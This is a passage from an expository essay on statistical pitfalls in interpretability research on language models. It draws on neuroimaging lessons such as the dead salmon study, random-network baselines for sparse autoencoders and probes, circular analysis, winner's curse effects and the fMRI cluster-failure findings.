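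Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate their procedure with a trial that compared two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. In one group of 15 comparisons, covering deaths and other events after treatment, nine had p-values below 0.05. Three of these, one on allergic reactions and two on bleeding, also meet the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/15, or 0.0033. The fourth smallest p-value, for deaths in hospital, was 0.0095, which is below its Benjamini-Hochberg limit of 4/15 × 0.05, or 0.0133. The fifth, at 0.0201, is above its limit of 0.0167, and all the larger p-values are above theirs. The trial's claim that the new treatment reduced deaths is therefore justified under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure but not under Bonferroni.

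When there are no real effects, as in the dead salmon's scan, controlling the false discovery rate at 0.05 gives the same protection as controlling the family-wise error rate at 0.05. Every discovery is then false, so both rates equal the chance of reporting at least one discovery. The two rates can differ only when some effects are real.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can have more features than a brain scan has voxels. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 131,072 features on one layer of the language model Llama-3-8B. If an analyst tested every feature for a link to some concept and none had one, a threshold of 0.05 would flag about 6,554 features by chance, and even the salmon study's 0.001 would flag about 131. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/131,072, or about 3.8 × 10⁻⁷. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is just as strict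 if only one feature passes, but if 1,000 pass, the threshold for the last of them is about 3.8 × 10⁻⁴, a thousand times more lenient.

### The case against strict correction

Correction also removes real effects. Bennett, Wolford and Miller (2009), in *The principled control of false positives in neuroimaging*, simulated an image of 10,000 pixels with a real signal in 2,500 of them. The uncorrected test detected 80% of the signal, Bonferroni 16% and false discovery rate control 54%. In numbers of pixels, this is roughly:

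| Rule | Real pixels found (of 2,500) | False pixels reported (of 7,500) |
|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05, uncorrected | 2,000 | 375 |
| Bonferroni at 0.05 | 400 | 0 |
| False discovery rate at 0.05 | 1,350 | 70 |

Lieberman and Cunningham (2009), in *Type I and Type II error concerns in fMRI research*, thought that the field was so preoccupied with false positives that it was missing real effects. Strict thresholds favour large effects, so they steer research towards the senses and movement and away from complex thought and emotion. Lieberman and Cunningham recommended a p-value below 0.005 in a cluster of at least ten voxels, which balanced the two kinds of error well in their simulations. They accepted that this would produce more false positives because failed replications would eliminate them.

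Bennett and colleagues cited a simulation in which the same rule, p below 0.005 with ten voxels, almost always produced "active" clusters from pure noise. The two results are compatible because a rule can produce at least one false cluster in nearly every study and still have a modest false discovery rate, as long as each study also contains many real effects. Lieberman and Cunningham's threshold therefore depends on there being many real effects to find, and an analyst usually doesn't know in advance whether there are.

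The two camps also disagreed about which errors later research corrects. Bennett, Wolford and Miller believed that later studies can recover a missed effect, but that a published false positive is hard to correct because failed replications are rarely published. As a graduate student, Miller had compared brain activity during true and false memories. None of his results survived statistical correction, and he never published them. Another group published uncorrected results on the same question in a major journal, and the studies that followed were difficult to replicate. Both views are plausible, and which is right depends on whether people publish failures. Where negative results stay hidden, as most unclear attribution graphs do, false positives are unlikely to be corrected.

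Lieberman and Cunningham's threshold was also easy to misuse. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* (Yeung, 2024) found 225 articles from 2019 to 2022 that cited the paper, 152 of them to justify a threshold. Only 30 of those used a threshold that the paper recommends. Another 44 used a corrected threshold, and 78 used a different uncorrected one, mostly without explaining why. The paper based its recommendation on simulations with a particular voxel size and amount of smoothing. None of the 108 articles with uncorrected thresholds matched both those settings and the recommended threshold.

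*An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites an earlier review that found no formal correction for multiple comparisons in 41% of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012. The survey's own figure for task-based fMRI papers with only uncorrected results is as low as 4.4% for those published in 2017.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In interpretability, the nearest thing to a dead salmon is a network with random weights. Researchers first used such networks to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that in 2018 Adebayo and colleagues showed the maps can still look plausible after the classifier's weights are randomised. A map that outlines the dog in a picture may therefore reflect the picture more than anything the classifier has learned.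 At about the same time, other researchers found that probes could extract a surprising amount of linguistic information from random networks.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same check to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on several randomised versions of each model. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance. In another, they did this but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model. A third version was the model before training.

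Heap and colleagues then scored 100 features from each SAE with a common automated method. A language model reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a description of it. The model is then given other texts with some tokens marked, and uses the description to judge which markings match the feature's real activity. If it does well, the feature counts as interpretable. For the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers. The smallest model showed a clearer gap.

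If features from a random network score high as often as features from a trained one, a high score is no evidence that a feature reflects anything the model has learned. An analyst who starts with one learned feature for every ten others will still have about the same ratio after keeping only the high-scoring features.

Heap and colleagues found that the features did differ in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, features at every depth tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. A feature that responds only to the word "serendipitous" is easy to describe, so it can score very well without being interesting. Heap and colleagues concluded only that the average interpretability score doesn't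 show whether SAEs find anything in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing there.

Korznikov and colleagues instead randomized parts of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. They trained some SAEs with the encoder frozen at random values and others with the decoder frozen at random values. In a third kind, the "soft-frozen" SAE, each decoder direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

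Most of their experiments used a middle layer of Gemma-2 2B, where each SAE had 73,728 features. Partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a probing test, which picks the single feature that best predicts a concept such as sentiment, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for the trained ones. In a final, causal test, Korznikov and colleagues changed features to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, while still answering that Parisians speak French. The partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72.

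These figures overstate how interchangeable the SAEs are. Only the soft-frozen version matched the fully trained SAE on editing; with a fully random encoder or decoder, the editing score was about 0.6. Reconstruction, the share of variation in the model's activity that the SAE reproduces, was 0.85 for a fully trained SAE and 0.79 for a soft-frozen one, but about 0.6 for the fully frozen ones. Only about 30% of features from SAEs with a random encoder had interpretability scores above 0.7.

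The soft-frozen SAEs can also learn more than their name suggests. The model's activity at this layer has 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space are almost always nearly perpendicular. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can also have a cosine of 0.6 to another direction learned in training, which is far more than chance would produce. Even when the decoder is fully frozen, the encoder can still learn when each feature should be active. Interpretability scores depend on when a feature is active, so a feature with a random direction can legitimately get a good score.

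The probing result is harder to explain away. The best single feature of an SAE with a fully random decoder predicted concepts as well as a trained SAE's best feature at one setting. Both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of the dictionary, since among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A user who searches a public dictionary for "the sentiment feature" and finds one has run the same kind of search as the salmon study, with more candidates.

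Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs with good scores recover the true features, using artificial data built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. Four kinds of SAE each reproduced 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all recovered features were among the most common. The simulated features were independent of each other, unlike those in real text, so the percentages may not hold for language models. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders, which attribution graphs use, and they do not assume that transcoders would show the same gaps.

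### A test against random networks

A random network can also serve as the basis of a formal test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux and colleagues, sets one out that works with any method that yields a score, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness. The analyst applies the method to the trained network and records the score, then repeats the whole procedure on B null networks. The p-value is

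p = (1 + number of null scores at least as good as the trained network's) / (B + 1)

The two added 1s count the trained network as one of the results. If it were no different from the null networks, its score would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all B + 1, so the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less would be at most 5%. This is true for any B, but a small B limits the strength of the evidence. Even if the trained network beats every null network, the p-value can't go below 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 null networks and 0.0099 for 100.

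Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks in each. The first used BERT, an older Google language model, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. At each layer, they averaged the model's activity over a sentence and trained a probe to predict whether the review was favourable. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the randomised networks. The gap widened in the later layers, so a larger experiment might find a difference there. A user who compared the probes only with guessing would have reported that BERT represents sentiment at every layer.

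The second task was to identify each word's part of speech, using 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers significantly outperformed the randomised networks. The effects were also much smaller than they had appeared against a baseline that always guesses the most common answer.

In the third task, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activity when given their names. The null networks kept the trained embeddings but had random weights in all the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. The random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the null networks. The trained layers had therefore learned something about geography, but much of what a probe could read was already in the embeddings.

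These tests involved one probe per layer, so 100 null networks were enough. Testing a dictionary of 131,072 features would take about 2.6 million, because the smallest p-value that B null networks can give is 1/(B + 1), which must be no larger than the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/131,072. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor. If every null network needed its own SAE, training them all on that processor would take about 3,600 years.

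The analyst can avoid this by comparing each feature with the best feature in each null network. For every null network, the analyst scores all the features but keeps only the highest score. A feature in the trained network then gets the p-value

p = (1 + number of null networks whose highest score is at least as good) / (B + 1)

With 19 null networks, a feature passes at 0.05 if it beats the highest score from each of them. If the trained network were no different from the others, its best feature would have a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first among the 20, so the chance of even one false positive is 5%. The threshold doesn't need to be divided again, because each null network already includes 131,072 chances for a lucky score. Nineteen SAEs would take about nine and a half days on the same processor. Brain imaging uses a similar method, permutation tests, which shuffle the data's labels.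 Bennett, Wolford and Miller considered such tests an ideal way to control family-wise error.

This approach also avoids the need to match features between networks. An SAE trained on a random network has its own features, and its feature number 5,943 has no particular connection to feature 5,943 of the original. The highest score can be compared without matching, as long as all the scores are on the same scale. But a feature has to score higher than the best of about 2.5 million null features, so many real but modest effects will fail. An analyst who wants to find more of them could use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead. If about 1,000 features were going to pass, it would require roughly 2,600 null networks, fewer than Bonferroni would but far more than 19.

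The choice of score matters more than any of this. With the automated interpretability score, a random network will probably have some feature that responds to a single word and scores almost perfectly. No trained feature could then do better, so the test would reject them all. If the score were higher for features that are abstract, or that affect the model's output, a trained feature could at least score above the random ones.

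### Why correction cures the salmon but not the network

The salmon's active voxels were extreme values in a large amount of noise. Raising the threshold above what noise can reach removed them, and a second scan would presumably have produced different ones. In an equivalent case from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues ran 300 film reviews through a randomised BERT and looked for correlations between sentiment and the main components of its activity. Several were significant at 0.05 without correction, and the team expected a correction to remove them.

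The probes are different because their results don't depend on luck. Suppose a probe on a random network classifies 60% of 1,000 reviews correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The p-value against guessing is about 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold for 131,072 tests. With 10,000 reviews, an accuracy of 53% would also pass. The probe really does beat guessing, so more data and stricter thresholds only confirm it. The mistake is to infer that the network has learned to recognise sentiment, and detecting that mistake requires a different comparison.

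Random networks can support such probes because they don't destroy the information in their inputs. A review that contains "terrible" is more likely to be unfavourable, and a random network still turns "terrible" into a different pattern of activity from "wonderful". Heap and colleagues give a simple mathematical version of this argument. Suppose an input x is a mixture of a few active features, so that x = Dz plus noise, where z lists how active each feature is and D holds their directions. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces WDz plus noise. The same few features are active, now with directions WD, and an SAE may well find them.

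Some experimental evidence supports this explanation. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that no word had the same embedding twice. The interpretability scores fell almost to chance. Since the scores drop when there is nothing to describe, the random networks evidently did contain something. Earlier work on chess also fits this explanation. SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess networks than in random ones, perhaps because a concept such as a knight fork, unlike the meaning of many words, is not present in any single part of the input.

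The explanation may not cover everything, because the architecture may add some structure of its own. When Heap and colleagues passed pure noise through a small random network, the output looked sparser than the input. They did not determine how much of their main result comes from the text and how much from the architecture. Features of the text that an SAE recovers are real, but features that come from the random layers alone may have no useful meaning.

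A high score in an untrained network is therefore not necessarily an error. The claim that a layer contains information about parts of speech can be true of both a trained network and a random one. The random network's score refutes only the stronger claim that the trained model has learned to compute parts of speech there. Similarly, some features of a trained model may accurately describe input that the model merely passes along, so Heap and colleagues' results do not show that such features are illusions.

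Which null network to use depends on the claim. In the geography experiment, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained embeddings, so their test measured what the layers had added. If they had also randomised the embeddings, the 45% that a probe can read from them would have counted as learned by the model, which in a sense it is. Two analysts could therefore both run the test correctly and still disagree about how much geography Pythia has learned. A reader could resolve the disagreement only if both had reported which weights they randomised.

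## Circular analysis: selecting and measuring on the same data

A correction for multiple tests determines which voxels or features an analyst may report, but not how large their effects are. Many analysts report the same score they used to select the feature, and this score is usually too high. A top score combines a real effect with good luck, and the luck does not carry over to new data. Neuroscientists call this mistake circular analysis, or double dipping.

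### Correlations that were too high

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) examined studies that correlated people's brain activity with their scores on a questionnaire or rating scale. Their paper, *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, first circulated as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience". In one study of 13 people, distress at being socially rejected correlated at 0.88 with activity in one brain region. In another, proneness to anxiety correlated at 0.96 with a region's response to angry speech. The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so a single small region would account for 92% of the differences in proneness to anxiety.

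Such figures are suspicious because both measures are noisy. A measure's reliability is, roughly, the correlation between two measurements of the same thing. Random error lowers the correlation one should expect to observe:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Vul and colleagues estimated the reliability of personality scales at about 0.8 and that of a voxel's measured activity at 0.7 or less. Even if personality and brain activity were perfectly related, the expected correlation between the measurements would be at most √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75 (they give 0.74). Many published correlations were higher.

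The published descriptions of methods were too brief to explain this, so Vul and colleagues wrote to the researchers behind 55 articles and got replies for 53. In 28 of those articles, the researchers had calculated a correlation for every voxel, selected the voxels with the highest correlations, and reported the correlation for those voxels from the same data. In *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* (2009), Vul and colleagues counted 78 correlations above 0.74, of which 66 came from analyses of this kind.

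They showed that the method can produce high correlations from random noise. They simulated experiments with 10 people and 10,000 voxels of noise, and kept the voxels that correlated positively with a random "personality score" at a p-value below 0.01. The average activity of those voxels correlated very strongly with the score, and the scatterplot looked convincing. They also searched 3,315 stocks over 10 trading days and found a set whose prices had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature on an Alaskan island.

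Selection can also create a false contrast. One study reported that activity in the insula correlated with jealousy in men (0.88) but not in women (−0.03), while a second region showed the reverse (0.88 in women and −0.07 in men). But the researchers had chosen the first region using the men's data and the second using the women's, so selection had inflated only the high correlations. An interpretability researcher who uses English prompts to pick a feature, then reports that it works in English but not in French, may be making the same mistake.

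### Double dipping in a real brain region

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, define a circular analysis as one whose assumptions distort its results. This most often happens when researchers select data by some criterion and then use the same data to calculate a result that depends on that criterion.

In their first example, people in a scanner saw pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scans to select voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions, and only then divided the scans into a training set and a test set. A classifier could identify both the type of object and the judgement task with more than 90% accuracy, but it did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers. When they selected the voxels without using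 the test set, accuracy for the task fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75%, which was still significant. The original selection had therefore exaggerated a real effect of object type and entirely created the apparent effect of task. Anyone who picks the best SAE features on a whole dataset before splitting it to train and test a probe repeats this error.

In the second example, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located the region by comparing A with D, correcting properly for multiple tests, and then compared A with B in the voxels they had selected. The test was significant at the 0.05 level in 20 of 100 runs, even though the true difference was zero. Voxels at the edge of the region were more likely to be included if noise had raised their activity in condition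 A.

Sorting data can have the same effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) describes neurons that a treatment does not affect on average. If researchers group the neurons by their activity before the treatment, activity will tend to rise in the low group and fall in the high group, because some of each group's starting values were extreme by chance.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%) and could not tell whether another 20 contained one. They did not conclude that all these papers were wrong, because some distortions are small and a paper's main claim may not depend on the distorted result.

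### The best of 131,072 meaningless features

Suppose an SAE has 131,072 features, none of which is related to a label such as "favourable review". An analyst calculates each feature's correlation with the label on the same 100 prompts and keeps the feature with the strongest correlation. If the features are independent, each correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.10. A given feature has about a 5 in a million chance of a correlation stronger than 0.44 in either direction. Across all 131,072 features, the expected number of such correlations is 0.64, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.64), or 47%. The selected feature will therefore typically have a correlation of about 0.44 in either direction. On 100 fresh prompts, its correlation will be zero, give or take 0.10.

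Real features are not independent, but this makes little difference. If the dictionary were equivalent to only 10,000 independent features, the best correlation would still be about 0.39. Using 1,000 prompts instead of 100 would help much more, lowering the best correlation among all 131,072 features to about 0.15.

A Bonferroni correction would reject the feature at 0.44, because the corrected threshold corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48. Another feature with a true correlation of 0.3 would reach 0.48 in only about 2% of such experiments, and the analyst would then report a correlation of at least 0.48. The correction makes it believable that a relationship exists, but it also guarantees that the reported correlation for this feature is far too large.

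### Inflated but not false

The replies to Vul and colleagues relied on this difference between whether an effect exists and how large it is. In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), Lieberman, Berkman and Wager argued that the usual analysis was a single valid step, a search of the whole brain for reliable correlations, and that the figures reported afterwards only described what the search had found. They simulated studies of typical size and found that noise alone rarely produced very high correlations. They accepted that selection inflates correlations but put the bias at about 0.12, which they considered modest.

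Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, argued that the simulations of pure noise were irrelevant because voxels that survive a valid correction are mostly or entirely real findings. They also pointed out that the ceiling of 0.74 applies to the true correlation in a population, not to the one observed in a small sample. They wrote that with 25 people, an observed 0.9 is entirely consistent with a true 0.7. That overstates the case, because a more accurate calculation puts 0.9 almost three standard errors above 0.7, which would be rare for a voxel chosen in advance. It would be much less surprising for the best of thousands of voxels, and this kind of selection is what Vul and colleagues were criticizing.

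Vul and colleagues conceded that any correlation below 1 can occur in a sample, and they did not object to a properly corrected search. But they showed that researchers had treated the correlations as the true sizes of the effects. One paper compared a selected brain measure, which accounted for 74% of the variation in how accurately people sense their own bodies, with an unselected questionnaire that accounted for 16%. Vul and colleagues also rejected Lieberman and colleagues' estimate that the bias was 0.12, because the bias varies between studies and because most of the unselected correlations in the literature had also been selected for publication by their significance. They knew of only one reanalysis with independent data, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56, a drop twice as large as the estimated bias.

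No one in the debate denied the inflation. *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"* (2009), another of the commentaries, called it a selection bias that was neither new nor unique to fMRI. In 1950, the psychologist Edward Cureton had chosen test questions by how well they predicted a random outcome, then measured the test's validity on the same data. He concluded that "Baloney!" was the only interpretation of a validity figure obtained this way.

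Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, who were on different sides of the debate, later answered a shared list of questions in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*. They agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of an effect's size, but disagreed about whether anyone should publish them, even with a warning.

The defenders were right that a valid correction protects the claim that an effect exists. This defence is weaker in interpretability because, as Burns and colleagues pointed out, nearly every part of a dense network has some effect on the output. A claim that a head "drives" a behaviour is about the size of its effect, which selection exaggerates.

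### The same loop in interpretability

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, defines a component's effect on a behaviour as the drop in performance from replacing the component's activity, averaged over all the prompts that make up the behaviour. An analyst can run only some of those prompts, so the measured average is an estimate.

A network, unlike a brain, responds identically each time to the same prompt, so chance enters only through the choice of prompts. An analyst can accurately report that a head had the largest effect on these 100 prompts, but selection inflates the figure if the analyst uses it to describe the behaviour in general.

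If none of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads had any average effect on a task, and their errors were independent, the largest measured effect would still be about 2.9 standard errors from zero. An effect 20 standard errors from zero will hardly change on new prompts, so selection has probably not inflated the measured effects of a well-studied circuit's main components by much. The effects most likely to shrink are those of heads that barely passed the selection threshold, like the voxels at the edge of Kriegeskorte and colleagues' region.

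Reporting an intervention's effect on the prompts used to tune it inflates the effect in the same way. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the resulting inflation in a related task, improving the written instructions for a language model. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of an instruction. The study compared how much the best version appeared to gain on a small selection set with how much it gained on held-out questions, which had played no part in the choice. Over nine settings, with selection sets of 8 to 256 questions, the shortfall was about what a simple model of noise predicts. If the true quality of the candidates and the noise both follow bell curves, then on average

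real share of the winner's lead = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true scores and σ is that of the noise. Suppose τ is 4 percentage points. A score on 16 right-or-wrong questions has noise of up to about 12.5 points, so as little as 9% of the winner's lead over the average candidate may be real. With 128 questions, the noise is at most about 4.4 points and at least 45% of the lead is real. Many demonstrations of interventions on language models use fewer than 16 prompts.

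Naming a feature from the texts that activate it most is another form of selection. If a feature is active in 10,000 texts and an analyst reads only the top 20, the label rests on 0.2% of the cases. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave BERT a large dataset of sentences, chose a neuron in its final layer and read the sentences that activated it most. Those sentences seemed to share a clear pattern, but when they repeated this with a different dataset, the same neuron appeared to represent something else.

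They attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's internal activity and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of English sentences. The sentences that activate a neuron most can share a subject because of what the dataset contains, even if the neuron does not represent that subject in general. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommended using several datasets. Splitting one dataset in half would probably not have exposed the illusion, because both halves would cover the same narrow range. The automated scoring that Heap and colleagues used tests each label on other texts, but if those texts come from the same source, a label can pass and still fail on texts from other sources.

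The features that look clearest in such lists may also be the wrong ones to study. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the most selective features often don't have the largest causal effects on the model's output. An analyst who chooses features for their selectivity still has to measure those effects.

### Held-out prompts, nested selection and shrinkage

The simplest fix is to choose the feature on one set of prompts, measure it on another and report the second measurement. *Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?* (2024) is an example from neuroscience. The researchers searched the whole brain in half of their data and found, among other things, a negative correlation between social ideology and the volume of a region called the anterior cingulate cortex. They publicly recorded this as a prediction before analysing the other half, where the correlation did not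 hold.

Splitting a small dataset makes real features harder to find. With only 50 prompts for selection, the best of the 131,072 meaningless features would have a correlation of about 0.58, so a real feature with a correlation of 0.3 would rarely be chosen over it. The held-out prompts would then show that the chosen feature was a false discovery, but the analyst would still not have found the real one. Nichols objected on similar grounds that brain imaging budgets are too limited to require double experiments. In interpretability, an analyst can often generate 1,000 more prompts at almost no cost. With that many for selection, the best meaningless feature would have a correlation of only about 0.15, well below the real feature's 0.3.

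If more prompts are hard to get, perhaps because people have to label them, the analyst can use cross-validation. With 100 prompts in five groups, the analyst selects a feature on 80 prompts, measures it on the other 20, and repeats this until each group has been the test set once. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the analyst has to redo the selection each time. An analyst who selects once on all 100 prompts and cross-validates only the measurement is still double dipping. The analyst may also end up selecting a different feature in each round, in which case the average result shows how well the selection method works but gives little information about any single feature.

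Each further choice, such as the strength of an intervention, needs its own prompts and has to be made before the final test. If an analyst gets a disappointing result, switches to another feature and tests again on the same prompts, those prompts have become part of the selection and are no longer an independent test. One benchmark for AI agents guards against this by withholding its evaluation texts.

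*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of how cues in a prompt sway a model's answers, follows most of this advice. For the small model Llama-3.2-1B, it chose which layer to examine on a development set and analysed the test set only once. It also reported an effect from the selection data separately, so that readers would not mistake it for a test result. That effect was small (0.0018) but distinguishable from zero, though not clearly larger than the effects of the control interventions.

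Lindquist and Gelman (2009), in *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*, proposed correcting for selection without splitting the data, by analysing all the voxels in one statistical model. The model pulls each estimate towards the overall average, and pulls the noisiest ones furthest. In the simplest case, it multiplies each estimate's distance from the average by τ² / (τ² + σ²), the same ratio as for the winner's lead. The scores of the 131,072 meaningless features vary no more than chance predicts, so the estimate of τ would be close to zero and the correlation of 0.44 would shrink to almost nothing. The method depends on a reasonable model of how real effects are distributed, and Lindquist and Gelman admit that their simplest version ignores correlations between voxels.

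### New prompts from the same template

Testing on held-out prompts protects against lucky selection, but an effect that is the same on new prompts can still be explained wrongly. *What Would Falsify It?* reports only one result that met its own standard of evidence. It acknowledges that the intervention may have outperformed its controls because it changed the model's activity more, not because it changed the cue. The study also found that the cue altered a 3-billion-weight model's answers in 63.8% of cases, compared with 29.7% for a 1-billion-weight model. Yet the cue was almost equally easy to read from both models' activity on held-out prompts, so the held-out scores were a poor guide to how much the cue affected the answers.

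A finding may also hold on new data because it repeats something already known. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that this related form of circular reasoning affected more than 3,000 studies in a decade. He recommends testing each proposed discovery against a model that already includes the established facts. In interpretability, comparison with a network with random weights can provide part of this test.

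The most common problem with held-out prompts is that they are too similar to the prompts used for selection. Researchers often generate prompts by putting different names and objects into one template, as in the indirect object identification task. If they select an attention head on half of these prompts and test it on the other half, they learn whether its effect extends to new names, but not whether it extends to sentences with a different structure.

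Brain imaging has the same problem, with people in place of templates. In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, the five researchers agreed that new scans of the same people are enough for a claim about those people, but a claim about the population needs new people. Nichols explained that each person's peculiarities appear in both halves of that person's data. Each template in interpretability likewise has its own peculiarities.

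Suppose an effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of a, and between prompts from one template with a standard deviation of b. With T templates and m prompts from each, the standard error of the average effect is

√(a²/T + b²/(T × m))

With a single template, more prompts reduce only the second term. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, 1,000 prompts from one template give a standard error of 0.20, while 1,000 prompts split evenly across 20 templates give 0.05. An analyst with only one template cannot estimate a, so they would calculate a standard error of about 0.016 from the 1,000 prompts instead of 0.20.

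Researchers have a practical reason for using simple templates. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) includes a study of how GPT-2 small chooses between a learned fact and a contrary statement in the prompt. The study used prompts with a simple structure because it is very hard to trace information through the model when the prompts are more varied. But only the tracing needs such simple prompts. An analyst can find a head with one template, write down what removing it should do, and check that prediction on prompts with many structures.

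## Faulty cluster statistics: one error shared by many users

An analyst who corrects for multiple tests and measures every effect on new data can still report too many false findings if the software miscalculates the p-values. Other users of the same software will make the same mistake. This happened in brain imaging, where the cluster tests in the three most common analysis packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, all relied on a wrong assumption about the noise in a scan.

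### How a cluster test works

Cluster tests use the similarity between neighbouring voxels, which the Bonferroni correction ignores. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* explains that two neighbouring voxels are less likely than one to pass a threshold by chance. A large group of active voxels is therefore better evidence of a real effect than an isolated voxel.

The software first keeps every voxel with a p-value below the cluster-defining threshold, usually 0.01 or 0.001, without correcting for the number of voxels. It then joins neighbouring voxels that passed the threshold into clusters and reports only the clusters above a minimum size. If the minimum is right, pure noise will produce a reportable cluster in only 5% of analyses, which is a family-wise error rate of 5%.

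The right minimum depends on how smooth the noise is, meaning how closely the noise in one voxel resembles the noise some distance away. Smoother noise forms larger clumps. SPM and FSL calculated the minimum from a mathematical theory of random fields, while AFNI generated artificial noise and counted the clusters in it. Both calculations assumed that the noise is equally smooth throughout the brain and that the correlation between voxels a distance r apart follows a Gaussian curve:

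f(r) = exp(−r² / 2b²)

where b sets the width of the curve. Real noise has a longer tail. Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017), who maintain AFNI, found in *FMRI Clustering in AFNI* that a mixture of a Gaussian and an exponential curve fits it well:

h(r) = a × exp(−r² / 2b²) + (1 − a) × exp(−r / c)

Suppose b is 5 mm, c is 10 mm and a is 0.5. At a distance of 20 mm, the Gaussian curve gives a correlation of 0.0003, while the mixture gives 0.07, about 200 times as much. Distant voxels are then more likely to cross the threshold together, so noise forms larger clusters than the Gaussian curve implies. The software therefore sets the minimum cluster size too low and reports some of these clusters as findings.

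A lenient first threshold makes this worse. At 0.01, many voxels pass and noise clusters can spread over distances where the tail matters, whereas at 0.001 the clusters mostly stay small.

### Three million analyses of people at rest

Researchers had usually tested the packages on simulated scans because real ones are expensive to collect. A simulation with Gaussian noise would have made the faulty calculation look correct. Once laboratories began to share their scans, *Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016) could test the packages on real noise.

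They had set out the procedure in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015). They used scans of 396 healthy people at rest, and analysed them as if the people had been alternating between a task and rest, for example every 10 seconds. For each analysis, they drew 20 or 40 people at random and either looked for activity in the whole group or split it in two and looked for a difference between the halves. Since nobody was doing a task, any significant cluster was a false positive. They ran 1,000 analyses for each combination of settings and counted how many produced at least one such cluster. The 2016 paper included scans from a third site, Oulu in Finland, and reported 3 million analyses in total.

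Tests of single voxels kept the error rate at or below 5%, but cluster tests did not:

| | First threshold 0.01 | First threshold 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended rate | 5% | 5% |
| Most results from SPM, FSL and AFNI | 15–40% | 5–15% |
| One AFNI example, with a software bug | 31.0% | 11.5% |
| The same example, with the bug fixed | 27.1% | 8.6% |

The ranges in the second row come from Cox and colleagues' summary. The rates varied less between packages than between thresholds. For one set of Beijing scans at the 0.01 threshold, the rates were 23–31% for AFNI, 13–20% for SPM and 14–18% for FSL's ordinary method. The rates for an alternative FSL method, FLAME1, were often below 5%, but it lost this advantage on scans of people doing real tasks.

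The bug had been in AFNI for 15 years. When the program smoothed its artificial noise, it treated the space outside the image as zeros and then rescaled the noise incorrectly, which made the minimum cluster size slightly too small. Eklund and colleagues were able to find the bug while investigating AFNI's high error rates because the code is public. AFNI's maintainers fixed it in May 2015 and logged the change as minor.

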